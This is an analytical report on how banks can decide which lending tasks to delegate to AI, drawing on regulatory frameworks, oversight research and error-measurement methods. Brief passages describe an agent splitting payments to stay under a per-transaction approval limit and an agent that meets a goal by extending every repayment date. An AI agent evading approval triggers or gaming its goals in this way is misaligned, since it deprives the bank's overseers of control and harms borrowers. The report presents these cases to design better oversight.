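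The framework also has four illustrative risk tiers. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes tier 4, the lowest, as covering uses that people control and that expose no customer or financial data. Tier 1, the highest, covers systems with significant autonomy and a possible impact on customers or finances. The OCC's examples put real-time credit decisions in tier 1 and AI-assisted underwriting in tier 2, according to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026).

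A system that prepares the packaging company's credit memo would therefore probably belong in tier 2, even though an officer makes the decision. It couldn't easily qualify for tier 4, because it reads a customer's accounts. But the OCC sets no mandatory scoring formula and attaches no fixed controls to a tier, according to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026).

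The OCC also suggests that a tool approved for internal research may need more review before it becomes "decision-relevant", according to Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026). For example, analysts might use an AI to look up industry trends and then begin pasting its answers into credit memos, where a mistake can affect a loan. The OCC adds that a bank may treat activity outside the approved purpose as a control failure even when the result looks reasonable.

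The OCC distinguishes between a human *in* the loop, who reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it, and a human *on* the loop, who monitors an independently running system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the choice may depend on the consequences, whether the bank can reverse the action, the system's autonomy and the number of cases.

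Either arrangement can fail if the person has too little time. Greenberg Traurig reports the OCC's concern that high-volume approvals may undermine oversight. If a proper check of a memo takes 30 minutes, an officer can check at most 16 in an eight-hour day. If the bank sends 60, the officer has eight minutes for each, and nobody can tell from the signatures that the checks were rushed.

Two accounts of the OCC's position agree that a reviewer needs the skills, information and authority to reject or stop what the AI does. PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026), which relies on a law firm's analysis, makes the position sound firmer than it is by reporting a warning that a person who just clicks "approve" doesn't count as real oversight. An analysis in the National Law Review concludes more cautiously that a process amounting to little more than clicking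 a button "will not necessarily provide meaningful oversight".

The framework creates no enforceable standards, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to use it to assess themselves. Mayer Brown notes that the framework's language is mostly permissive, such as "may" and "could". But examiners may refer to it when they inspect a bank, so ignoring it would be risky.

### Reasons for refused applicants

American law is more demanding once a lender refuses someone credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its main regulation, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify a consumer of its decision. It must give the main reasons for a refusal, stated specifically, or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying that the applicant did not reach the minimum score, or citing the lender's internal policies, isn't specific enough.

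If the lender relied on a credit report in refusing credit, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the agency that supplied the report and explain the applicant's rights to get a free copy and dispute errors. The lender has these duties whether a person or a machine made the decision.

Business borrowers have a weaker right to reasons. A company with annual revenue above $1 million is entitled to written reasons only if it asks for them within 60 days of learning of the refusal. If its bank were American, the packaging company, with half-year sales of £5.6 million, would have to ask.

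Lenders must give reasons for refusing credit, which limits what they can delegate to AI. According to Legal 500, one of the OCC's risk factors is whether a bank can trace an output to a rationale that would support a refusal notice. An AI's explanation may not match what determined its recommendation, so a lender that asks it for reasons only after the decision could send a fluent, specific notice that gives the wrong reasons.

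EU applicants have a comparable right when the decision is automated. In the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract of about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the customer could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used. Providing only a complex formula would not satisfy this right. Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the role a high-risk system played in a decision, even when a person made the decision using the system's output.

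### When must an AI agent ask for approval?

An AI agent may take hundreds of actions in the time a person needs to review one. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, addressed this in 12 practices that it published in final form on 15 October 2026. The FSB now considers more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses. Firms should set clear, risk-based triggers that require an agent to seek approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), a Greek report, adds that the level of oversight should depend on how important, risky, autonomous, complex and explainable the use is.

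Reuters' *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026) reported that the June draft had already proposed human approval for high-risk actions, such as transactions above a certain amount. A limit on each transaction is easy to get around. If an agent needs approval only above £10,000, it can make 40 payments of £9,000 and move £360,000 without approval. A sensible trigger would also cover the total paid in a day and to any one recipient.

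The FSB's draft suggested that firms could adapt their staff controls and treat agents as "synthetic employees". The final version drops the comparison and warns that agents don't reason like people and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. For example, an agent told to reduce the number of overdue loans might extend every repayment date. Most employees would realise that the bank didn't want that, so nobody would think to write a rule against it.

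Agents can also change after approval. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the FSB's warning that new tools or prompts may change an agent's actions and capabilities. A trigger strict enough for an agent that could only read accounts may be too weak once the agent can email borrowers.

Approval triggers work best for actions that a computer can recognise, such as a payment or a message. They do little to catch an agent that leaves the notice clause out of a credit memo, because no single step crosses a limit. The OCC's concern with tools that become "decision-relevant" better addresses that problem.

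The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (June 2026 draft) doesn't bind firms or governments. It includes the standard notice that FSB decisions create no legal rights or obligations. National authorities decide whether to turn its practices into rules.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank, took a similar approach in guidelines it proposed in November 2025. Financial firms would rate each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it. Reliance is a useful addition because, as in the SCHUFA case, it depends on what people do with the output as well as what the system can do. For example, a memo-writing tool would get a higher rating at a bank where officers rarely open the source documents.

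Britain has so far kept its existing rules. Under the Senior Managers Regime, named executives answer for particular parts of a firm's business, and under the Consumer Duty, firms must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The FCA's Mills Review leaves both unchanged, though in *Report issued by the Mills Review*, A&O Shearman expects the regulator to clarify how they apply to autonomous AI. This approach keeps a person responsible without requiring that person to approve each decision.

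The Mills Review predicts that people's role will shrink in stages. *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*, a summary by the law firm TLT, describes five roles. The person is first an operator who uses AI as a tool, then a collaborator who plans and acts with it. In the third role, the AI compares options and recommends one. In later roles, people mainly set limits, grant permissions and oversee results. TLT expected the FCA's examples of good and poor practice, planned for later in 2026, to give firms clearer benchmarks.

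The FCA's view is that better models still need controls. Freshfields (2026) quotes the review's statement that capable models still need "human oversight as more is delegated to them". The law firm concludes that better models increase the need for controls, which goes a little further than the quotation. The quotation links the need for oversight to how much firms delegate, so a bank that installed a better model but delegated nothing new to it might need no extra oversight.

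### Doubts from a central banker

Sarah Breeden, deputy governor of the Bank of England, argued that it is "unlikely to be realistic" to have a person involved in every action an AI agent takes (*Agents of change*, speech at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra, 30 June 2026). She added that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that regulators might need more sophisticated ones.

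Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, called the speech a potential shift because the Bank had insisted for years that existing frameworks were enough. Some of the banks and insurers at the Bank's meetings in late 2025 had already raised similar doubts.

Breeden was talking about payments and trading, and her remark is much less convincing for corporate loans. An AI that books a holiday may make several purchases within seconds, and asking the customer to approve each one would defeat the purpose of using it. The packaging company's bank makes one decision over days or weeks, so a person has time to read the file. Her remark applies to lending mainly where a bank makes many small, fast decisions, such as raising credit card limits.

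Her proposals for payments and trading would still have people make the important choices in advance, or step in when something went wrong. For payments, she wanted regulators and industry to work out how customers can securely authorise an agent to make several transactions, and who is liable when one is wrong. For trading, she suggested exploring market-wide limits or switches that would stop trading if faulty AI models caused a crash.

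This is compatible with the FSB's practices, which call for approval at certain points and not for every action. Regulators still have to decide how to protect customers between those points. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, the June draft encouraged banks to use AI to monitor other AI as human oversight reaches its limits. Such monitors can keep up with an agent, but models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so a monitor could miss the errors that the agent is most likely to make.

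### Can oversight rules make things worse?

The legal scholar and data scientist Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. In "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022), he examined 41 policies. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials could overrule an algorithm, and others required officials' involvement to be meaningful. Green found little evidence that people can provide the oversight these policies call for.

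Green also argues that the policies legitimise flawed systems. An agency that might otherwise have to abandon an unreliable algorithm can say that an official checks every result. This reassures the public, and if something goes wrong, the blame falls on the official instead of those who chose the algorithm. This resembles Elish's "moral crumple zone", but Green also objects to the law itself for giving the agency this excuse.

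Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify why an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works, rather than assume it does. The public could then review the plan and approve or reject it. A private bank could not easily copy this process in full because it doesn't seek public approval for its lending software, but a supervisor could ask it for the same evidence.

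Defenders of the EU's approach can reply that Article 14 is only one of several safeguards. Developers of high-risk systems must also manage risks, use suitable data and meet accuracy standards, so in principle they can't rely on human oversight to excuse a bad system. This reply is weaker when a system is exempt from the high-risk rules because its task is preparatory, as the person who makes the decision may then be the only safeguard.

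Other researchers accept much of the criticism but want to improve oversight. In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that developers and organisations leave most of the work of oversight to users. Companies tell people to double-check an AI's output but rarely give them an effective way to do it, and long use of the AI weakens the skills that checking requires. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to give the overseer's needs as much weight as the agent's abilities, and organisations to take steps to keep people's skills from fading.

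Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, also accepts that oversight policies often fail to prevent harm, but thinks the debate focuses too much on one person and one machine. She argues that how well oversight works depends on relationships among the people around the system. In a bank, an officer who repeatedly finds missing clauses needs someone who will listen and can get the software changed. If the officer's manager treats each query as a delay, a legal right to reject the AI's memo may make little difference.

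Neither Green nor his critics defend a signature without real review. They differ mainly on what should happen before there is good evidence. Green would make an agency show that its oversight works before it uses the algorithm. Article 14 requires developers to make effective oversight possible but doesn't require a bank to measure how many material errors its officers catch.

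## How can an organisation work out which steps to delegate?

For each step, an organisation can compare the cost of having AI prepare the information and a person review it with the cost of having people do all the preparation. Both totals must include the expected loss from errors that nobody catches. The calculation is simple, but it requires the AI's error rate and the reviewer's detection rate, and few organisations have measured either.

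The method has five steps:

1. Split the work wherever the output changes, or wherever the test for accepting it changes. Copying EBITDA from the accounts is one task, and accepting an add-back is another.
2. Estimate what an uncaught material error in each task would cost.
3. Measure how often the AI makes such errors on the organisation's own files, and what share of them reviewers catch.
4. Compare the total cost with and without AI, and with more or less review.
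5. Keep sampling once the AI is in use, and measure again when the model, the instructions or the type of file changes.

### The cost rule

Let *p* be the chance that the AI's work contains a material error, *d* the detection rate and *L* the loss from an uncaught error. Reviewers miss a share 1 − *d* of the errors, so

Expected residual loss = *p*(1 − *d*)*L*

If an AI makes an error with probability *p*, a reviewer catches it with probability *d*, and an uncaught error causes a loss *L*, then review lowers the expected loss by *pdL*. Review is worthwhile when that reduction exceeds its cost. In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) derives an equivalent rule and concludes that no single confidence threshold suits every field in a document. An AI may be equally likely to misread a phone number and a loan balance, but only the balance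 justifies much checking, because an error there would cause a larger loss.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose it costs £45 for AI to prepare the packaging company's credit memo and an officer to review it. Of the AI's drafts, 4% contain a material error, and officers catch 60% of those errors, which leaves a residual error of 1.6%. An analyst's memo costs £240 and has a residual error of 1%. AI is cheaper when

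45 + 0.016*L* < 240 + 0.010*L*

which means when *L* is below £32,500. The table shows the total expected cost per memo for two values of *L*.

| | AI, officers catch 60% | AI, officers catch 80% | Analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation and review | £45 | £45 | £240 |
| Residual error | 1.6% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Total if *L* is £10,000 | £205 | £125 | £340 |
| Total if *L* is £100,000 | £1,645 | £845 | £1,240 |

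If officers catch 80% of the errors, AI is cheaper at every *L*, because it costs less than the analyst and leaves fewer errors. The turning point is a detection rate of 75%. If officers caught only a third of the errors, about the same share as doctors caught in faulty draft messages, AI would be cheaper only when *L* was below £11,700. The same software could therefore suit every loan or only small ones, depending on who reviews its work and how.

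Better review is also worth paying for. When *L* is £100,000, raising the detection rate from 60% to 80% saves £800 per memo, more than three times what the analyst costs. A model that made half as many errors would save the same amount, as long as officers checked its work just as carefully.

### Why reviewers may check less

Officers may check less carefully as the AI improves. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who knows the AI's error rate and weighs the time spent checking against the consequences of a missed error. As the AI improves, this worker spends less time checking, and the share of work that goes out with an error stays the same. That share falls only once the AI is so accurate that checking is no longer worth the time. The exact result depends on simplifying assumptions, such as that each draft contains at most one important error.

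Lijo also tested what happens when a reviewer trusts the AI too much, using an AI model as the reviewer. The reviewer checked 40 briefs, each with nine figures from company filings, and 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure. It caught every error when the prompt gave the true error rate. When the prompt gave the rate as 3%, the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 briefs, and 22.5% of all the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Human reviewers may behave differently, but a bank should tell its officers the measured error rate rather than a vendor's optimistic estimate.

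Officers may also check too little because they bear only part of the loss. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) shows mathematically that this can happen without any bias or carelessness. Suppose a missed error costs the bank £100,000 and the officer £1,000 in lost bonus, and the officer values the effort of a proper review at £40. With the error and detection rates above, the review saves the bank an expected £2,400 but the officer only £24, so the officer is better off skimming. In the paper's model, a small difference in checking ability can also move a worker from careful checking to none.

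### How to measure the error rate

To measure *p*, the bank draws a random sample of files and has people work out the same facts from the source documents without seeing the AI's output. Otherwise they might repeat its mistakes, as the radiologists did with wrong mammogram ratings. Someone else then settles any differences and decides which are material. The sample must be random because checking only the files that officers found suspicious would miss the most plausible errors.

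A similar check on finished memos measures the errors that remain after review, and comparing the two results gives the detection rate. If 4% of drafts and 1.6% of reviewed memos contain material errors, reviewers have removed 60% of the errors. Lonkar also recommends counting the correct outputs that reviewers change needlessly, since review can add errors too.

The American food-aid programme SNAP already measures its payment errors in a similar way. Chohlas-Wood (2026) explains in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* that each state draws a random sample of households every month. Auditors re-examine the files, interview people again and collect new information. They count a payment as an error only if it is wrong by more than a set amount ($56 in fiscal 2024), much like a materiality test. The interviews can reveal income that an applicant never reported, whereas a bank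 that checks only the loan file would miss any debt that the packaging company left out.

The sample often has to be large. If *n* files are checked and none has an error, the 3/*n* rule puts the error rate below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 files without an error.

Even a rough estimate of the error rate takes many files. If checkers find 12 errors in 300 files, the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 7%. With the other figures in the loan example unchanged, AI would be cheaper at every *L* if the rate were 2%, but only when *L* is below about £11,000 if the rate were 7%. If checkers found 120 errors in 3,000 files, the limit on *L* would be between about £21,000 and £54,000. A bank that makes 200 such loans a year can't collect that much evidence quickly, so it should plan for the higher error rate.

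The bank also needs separate estimates for different kinds of fact. *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a case study of AI extracting data from health research, found that 25% of cost figures were incorrect, compared with 9% of patient characteristics. But the AI omitted patient characteristics more often than cost figures, so which kind it handled worse depends on whether omissions count as errors.

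Auditing uses the same staff whose time the AI is meant to save. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) simulated this trade-off on past transactions, using a conventional fraud model. The system could approve payments automatically only if random audits showed that errors were rare enough, and analysts handled the rest. The table shows how many payments people had to review in total for one set of online transactions.

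| Share of payments audited at random | Share that people reviewed in total |
|---|---|
| 5% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 37.6% |

An audit rate of 5% produced too little evidence to justify much automation. Above 10%, the audits took more time than the extra automation saved. The best rate was different for other data, so 10% is not a general standard.

### Where the cost rule breaks down

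The rule uses averages, so it can miss errors concentrated in one group of borrowers. Suppose the AI misreads every lease written on a particular template. The average error rate may still be 4%, but the errors will be concentrated among borrowers who use that template, perhaps all tenants of one landlord, and the bank could face many bad loans at once. Lonkar also warns that documents from one template are not independent evidence, so 3,000 clean files are less reassuring if they come from only a few sources.

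Multiplying an average error rate by an average loss can also understate the risk, because large loans tend to have complicated files, where errors are more likely. Suppose half of a bank's loans have a 1% error rate and a £10,000 loss per error, while the other half have a 7% rate and a £190,000 loss. The averages are 4% and £100,000, which give an expected loss of £4,000 per loan before review, but the true figure is £6,700. The bank should therefore apply the rule to each type of loan separately.

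For some losses, any figure for *L* would be arbitrary. If the Home Office wrongly refuses an asylum claim, for example, the applicant may be sent back to danger. An organisation can instead set a maximum residual error and look for the cheapest arrangement that meets it. Lonkar proposes a separate limit for each critical kind of error, such as wrong amounts, periods or names, so that good results on easy fields can't offset bad results on important ones.

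The rule also doesn't account for whether people enjoy the work. In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026) asked 800 people to assign imaginary projects to a worker or an AI. Participants were willing to give up some accuracy so that the worker could do more enjoyable tasks, but less so when the stakes were high. Officers may find checking memos duller than analysing companies, and a bank that ignores this could lose the people whose skill the review depends on.

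Measurements also go out of date. Deng proves that past audits can't guarantee today's error rate without an assumption about how fast it can change. In the online payments data, the system could automate 84.4% of payments if Deng assumed no change, but only 5.4% if the error rate could rise each day by 2.5% of the permitted maximum. A model update can change the error rate overnight, so the bank should repeat its test before switching to a new version.

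The AI's error rate on ordinary files is a poor guide to its error rate on unusual ones. A bank can use simple rules to send unusual files to a person, for example when the borrower is in a new industry or has no audited accounts. Letting the AI abstain could also help, but only if it recognises that a case is unusual.

### A check for each step

The table applies the method to the packaging company's loan. The allocations are starting points, and a bank's own measurements could change them.

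| Step | Who does it at first | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| Locating | AI searches the whole file | A person reads a random sample of the pages that the search left out |
| Extracting | AI fills in the template | The officer compares each critical figure with its row and column in the source |
| Calculating | Ordinary code | Separate code repeats the calculation and tests whether totals agree |
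| Summarising | AI writes a draft | The officer lists the facts that could change the decision and looks for each one in the source |
| Recommending | The officer, before seeing any AI proposal | The bank compares the officer's and the AI's proposals with how past loans turned out |
| Approving | A person, or a written policy for small routine loans | A second officer decides a random sample again without seeing the first decision |
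| Paying | Ordinary software, after approval | Software matches the payee and amount to the approval and delays large payments |

To check the locating step, a person has to sample the pages the search rejected, because the pages it found don't show what it missed. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) applies the 3/*n* rule here. If a person reads 300 rejected pages and none matters, at most about 1% of all rejected pages are likely to matter. A loan file with 400 rejected pages could therefore still contain four important ones. A bank that wants to test ten search settings at once, with the same overall confidence, needs to sample about 530 rejected pages for each setting.

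When extracting figures, a link to the right page is not enough. Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, used a conventional keyword search to look for 18 figures in the annual reports of three banks. One was Barclays' £36 million allowance for a category of British mortgages called Stage 1. The top result was a different page that also had a £36 million figure for British mortgages in the same year. But that figure was the total of a different adjustment, and the Stage 1 amount in the same table was £7 million. An officer who only checked that "£36 million" appeared on the page would have accepted the wrong source.

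For calculations, Lonkar suggests tests such as whether each bank balance equals the previous balance plus money in minus money out. A test can fail without any mistake by the AI, because the borrower's own document may be inconsistent, and wrong figures can pass because they add up by coincidence.

Summaries take the most work to check, because finding an omission means reading the source. A second AI could reduce this work by pointing officers to possible problems. Chohlas-Wood simulated this for SNAP, assuming that a reviewer needs five minutes to check a problem flagged by AI and ten minutes to search one part of a file without a flag. Reviewing the files that a statistical model rated as riskiest typically cost about seven times as much as combining those ratings with AI flags, among the places where both methods brought payment errors below 6%.

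The simulation also assumed that the AI would flag 80% of the errors it could detect and that 80% of its flags would be correct, so it shows what such a tool might achieve, not what one has achieved. AI flags alone did not bring Massachusetts below 6%, because the AI could detect too few of the errors from the files.

*L* is large for approving and paying, so a check can be worthwhile even when the error rate is very low. Software can check payments because it compares an account number with an approval more reliably than a tired person can.

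### An untested matrix for accounting

In a paper dated 22 November 2026, Huang and colleagues also propose a way to divide accounting work. They sort each task by its stage and by how someone would decide whether the result is acceptable. Some results can be traced or recalculated using fixed criteria, while others require a choice between assumptions that reasonable people could defend.

| Stage | Fixed criteria | Choice between defensible views |
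|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition | AI helps to extract and a person checks coverage | A person leads |
| Analytical synthesis | AI leads and a person verifies | AI offers options and a person selects one |
| Evaluative judgement | AI structures the analysis and a person gives the opinion | A person leads and AI argues the other side |
| Professional communication | AI drafts and a person signs off | A person leads and AI helps with formatting and citations |

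The second distinction is useful because a step's stage doesn't always show whether the step requires judgement. Checking a correct debt ratio against an approved limit is part of the judgement stage, but it has only one right answer. Deciding whether to believe a manager's email about new financing requires judgement, even though it is part of gathering data.

The matrix keeps a person responsible for every conclusion, even when an error would do little harm, whereas the cost rule could justify automating a low-value step completely. Huang and colleagues base the matrix's requirement on professional responsibility, not on a prediction that people will be more accurate. The matrix helps a bank split the work but can't show how much checking each part needs.

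Huang and colleagues describe the allocations as untested hypotheses. They also set five conditions that an organisation should meet before it tries letting AI lead a task: fixed criteria, access to the important sources, a successful local test of the exact version in use, output that someone can check independently, and a responsible person to settle exceptions. If the organisation doesn't know whether it meets a condition, it should assume it doesn't.

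Two people used the scheme to sort 20 invented cases. They agreed on the stage every time, but both settled on a single answer to the second question in only 12 cases. Staff at a bank might therefore disagree about which tasks need judgement, and the answer matters most for those tasks.

### A task-by-task test of evidence synthesis

Testing each task separately gives better evidence about what to delegate than a general allocation rule. *Knowledge Synthesis Review Framework* (Shafqat, Patterson and Liss, August 2026) compared four AI systems on a review of 244 documents about AI and work. The systems had to choose relevant documents, extract details such as titles and authors, analyse each document and combine the findings.

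Claude Sonnet 4 was the most accurate at choosing documents, at 82.8%, while GPT-5 found the largest share of the relevant ones, 91.8%. If missing a relevant document is worse than including an unnecessary one, GPT-5 could be the better choice despite its lower accuracy. All four systems matched more than 90% of titles and sources, but up to 40% of their attempts at authors and references were partly or completely wrong.

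In the analysis, experts rated summaries of methods and main findings about 4 out of 5, but discussions of future directions only 2.9 to 3.5. Shafqat and colleagues conclude that performance declined most in analysis and synthesis. The study supports this only loosely, because it used percentages for some tasks and ratings for others, and an 83% accuracy rate is not on the same scale as a rating of 4 out of 5.

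The four systems date from 2025, so their scores are out of date. The study's design is more useful than the scores because a bank could test each part of its own work in the same way and assign each part to the system that does it best. Shafqat and colleagues did not test whether dividing the work like this beats using one system throughout, or measure the time or money it saves.

### How much time is left after checking?

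AI usually saves some time even after checking, but much less than its speed suggests. In *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, the AI took about 27 seconds to extract data from a medical study. With human review, the job took just under 14 minutes, nearly all of it spent checking. This was still 22 minutes faster than extraction by hand.

Other studies of extraction found smaller time savings. In *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*, two researchers took an average of 83 seconds per task with AI and 114 seconds without it, a saving of 27%. Their accuracy rose from 80% to 85% with AI. *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, a randomised trial, reports average times of 27.5 minutes with AI and 34.5 minutes without. The trial was small, so this difference could be due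 to chance. Every answer was correct in both groups.

Professional work that takes a day shows a larger gap between the AI's speed and the actual saving. OpenAI announced its benchmark *GDPval* (2025) with the claim that AI could complete such tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. Lijo restates the benchmark's own figures with the review included. An expert needs 404 minutes for an average task, while GPT-5 needs about 4.5 minutes to produce a draft and the expert needs 109 minutes to review it. Graders preferred the AI's work to the expert's 39% of the time. If the expert redoes the other 61% from scratch, then

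Speed-up = 404 / (4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404) ≈ 1.12

The work is therefore about 12% faster, not 100 times faster. This estimate is pessimistic, because an expert could repair many drafts instead of starting again, and newer models produce better drafts. If the expert had to redo only 20% of the drafts, the work would be about 2.1 times as fast. But even if every draft were perfect, the work would be only 3.6 times as fast, because the review still takes 109 minutes. To speed it up further, the organisation would have to check faster or check less.

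AI can also slow people down. Lijo re-analysed an experiment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, in which experienced programmers took about 19% longer when they used the AI tools of early 2025.

Delegating a step to AI can save time and still not be worthwhile if mistakes take too long to correct. In another experiment that Lijo discusses, consultants worked on a business problem that the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants with GPT-4 and some training in using it finished in 26 minutes, compared with 38 minutes for those without AI, but only 60% of them got the right answer, compared with 84.5%. Lijo calculates that the AI was worth using only if someone could correct a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes.

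None of these studies involved lending, so a bank would have to measure its own savings. It could assign loan files at random to officers with and without AI and record the time from opening the file to finishing the memo. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of AI's economic value, counts the time experts using AI spend setting up the task, writing prompts, waiting, reviewing and correcting. Checkers could then examine memos from both groups without knowing which had used AI, and the bank could replace the invented costs and residual errors in the loan example with its own measurements.

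## What must change before more can be delegated?

A bank could delegate more work to AI systems if they identified the cases they are likely to get wrong, linked each claim to supporting evidence, and were paired with better automatic checks. Better models should help with all three, but they will do much less about vendors that change a model without warning, errors that nobody reports, and contracts that leave the user with most of the loss.

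| Change | Failure it addresses | Further step it could allow |
|---|---|---|
| Systems pass on doubtful cases | Confident wrong answers | Accepting routine fields that nobody has reviewed |
| Tested links to the source | A figure taken from the wrong place | Sampling figures instead of comparing every one |
| Better automatic checks | Errors that reviewers overlook | The first review of a credit memo |
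| Resistance to manipulative documents | A borrower who steers the summary | Being the only reader of routine documents from outsiders |
| Notice, access and records from vendors | Unnoticed changes in accuracy | Running a tested step for longer between full tests |
| Incident reports and settled liability | Repeated errors and disputed losses | Small decisions that the bank can reverse |

### Passing on doubtful cases

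Software usually abstains by using a confidence threshold. It scores each answer, accepts those above the threshold and passes the rest to a person. A higher threshold lowers the error rate among accepted answers but leaves people with more work. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) calls the choice of threshold the central problem.

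Suppose an AI reads the total debt in 1,000 loan files and gets 50 wrong. These invented figures show the trade-off:

| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong among accepted | Passed to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 0 |
| 0.80 | 850 | 17 (2%) | 150 |
| 0.95 | 600 | 3 (0.5%) | 400 |

At the highest threshold, people check 400 files, although the AI had read 353 of them correctly.

The method works only if wrong answers tend to get lower scores, but a language model's confidence in its own answers is a poor guide to whether they are right. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) tested six open models on tasks such as extracting names and answering questions. Their average confidence ranged from 74% to 97%, while their error rates ranged from 3% to 80%.

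Evidence from outside the model works better. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at OCBC, a bank in Singapore, for reading invoices and order forms. For each value it reads, the system checks whether the text is legible, whether the value appears where similar documents put it, whether the figures obey rules such as net plus tax equals total, and whether a second AI model reads the same value. A statistical model combines these signals into a probability that the value is correct.

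The AI models' own confidence signals ranked a correct value above a wrong one 54% to 74% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The combined score did so at least 90% of the time. In one case, a model mistook the time a page was printed for the date of issue and reported 94% confidence, while the combined score was 8%.

The next table shows what share of fields the system could accept while keeping errors among them at or below a target.

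| Documents | Model's own confidence, 10% target | Full system, 10% target | Full system, 5% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real invoices | 0.1–1.6% | 49% | 28% |
| Synthetic invoices | 0.1–7.0% | 72% | 68% |
| Advertising order forms | 0.1–2.9% | 71% | 41% |

This is a large improvement, but the targets are too loose for lending. If each field had an independent 5% chance of error, only about 36% of 20-field templates would be fully correct. Jin and colleagues describe a single wrongly accepted amount as a critical error, yet they report no target below 5%.

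With a much stricter target, a bank could stop reviewing simple fields on familiar forms. The system has the least information to work from when it has processed no similar layout, so a person would often still review a small manufacturer's scanned accounts.

### What a guaranteed error rate covers

OCBC's system sets its threshold with a conformal method, a statistical technique that turns scores into a guarantee about error rates. Using a sample of documents with known correct values, the bank finds a threshold that keeps the error rate among accepted answers below the target, with a chosen level of confidence. The guarantee holds even if the scores are poor, but the system then accepts very few answers.

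Even perfect scores can't avoid a minimum amount of human work when the AI makes too many mistakes overall. Let *e* be the AI's error rate on all cases, *t* the target and *s* the share it accepts. At most *ts* errors can be among the accepted cases, and at most 1 − *s* among the rest, so *e* can't exceed *ts* + (1 − *s*). Rearranging gives the limit that Kotte uses:

Share passed to a person ≥ (*e* − *t*) / (1 − *t*)

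If an AI is wrong on 20% of fields and the bank wants 5% errors among those it accepts, people must handle at least 16% of the fields. This calculation also shows whether a bank needs better scores or a better model. On the synthetic invoices, one of OCBC's two models read only 60.2% of fields correctly by a strict standard, so with a 10% error target, no system could accept more than 66.9% of its readings. OCBC's system accepted 66.3% before it brought in the second model, so better scores could have added almost nothing. On real invoices it accepted 39% out of a possible 57%, so better scores would help there.

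The guarantee covers the average error rate, so the rate can still be high for one type of document. It also assumes that new cases resemble the test cases. Kotte moved systems to different datasets in 16 tests where the error rate exceeded the target, and a fixed threshold missed the target in 14 of them. A monitor that was given the correct answer after every case avoided this by certifying none of the 16. But to supply those answers, a bank would have to do the work it hoped to save.

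### Guarantees for summaries

Abstention suits single fields better than whole summaries, because one doubtful sentence can cause the system to discard a useful draft. Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees*, instead use a conformal method to decide which sentences of a document to keep. Suppose a bank wants at least 80% of the important sentences to survive in at least 80% of documents:

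1. People mark the important sentences in 100 documents.
2. A language model scores the importance of every sentence from 0 to 1.
3. For each document, software finds the highest cut-off that would still keep 80% of the marked sentences.
4. The software sorts the 100 cut-offs from lowest to highest and adopts the 20th.
5. In a new document, it keeps every sentence that scores at least that much.

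If the new document resembles the other 100, its cut-off is equally likely to fall in any of the 101 places in a ranking with theirs. Twenty of those places are below the adopted cut-off, so the chance that the new document's cut-off falls below it is 20/101, or just under 20%.

In tests on company earnings calls, the best scoring model let the software remove 37% of the sentences. An officer would have to read the other 63%, although experts had marked only about 10% as important. When Kuwahara and colleagues simply told a model how much important information to keep, only 55% to 70% of its summaries met the target. The guarantee covers sentences copied word for word. When a model rewrote them as smooth prose, it lost some of the content, but the result was still much better than a summary requested directly.

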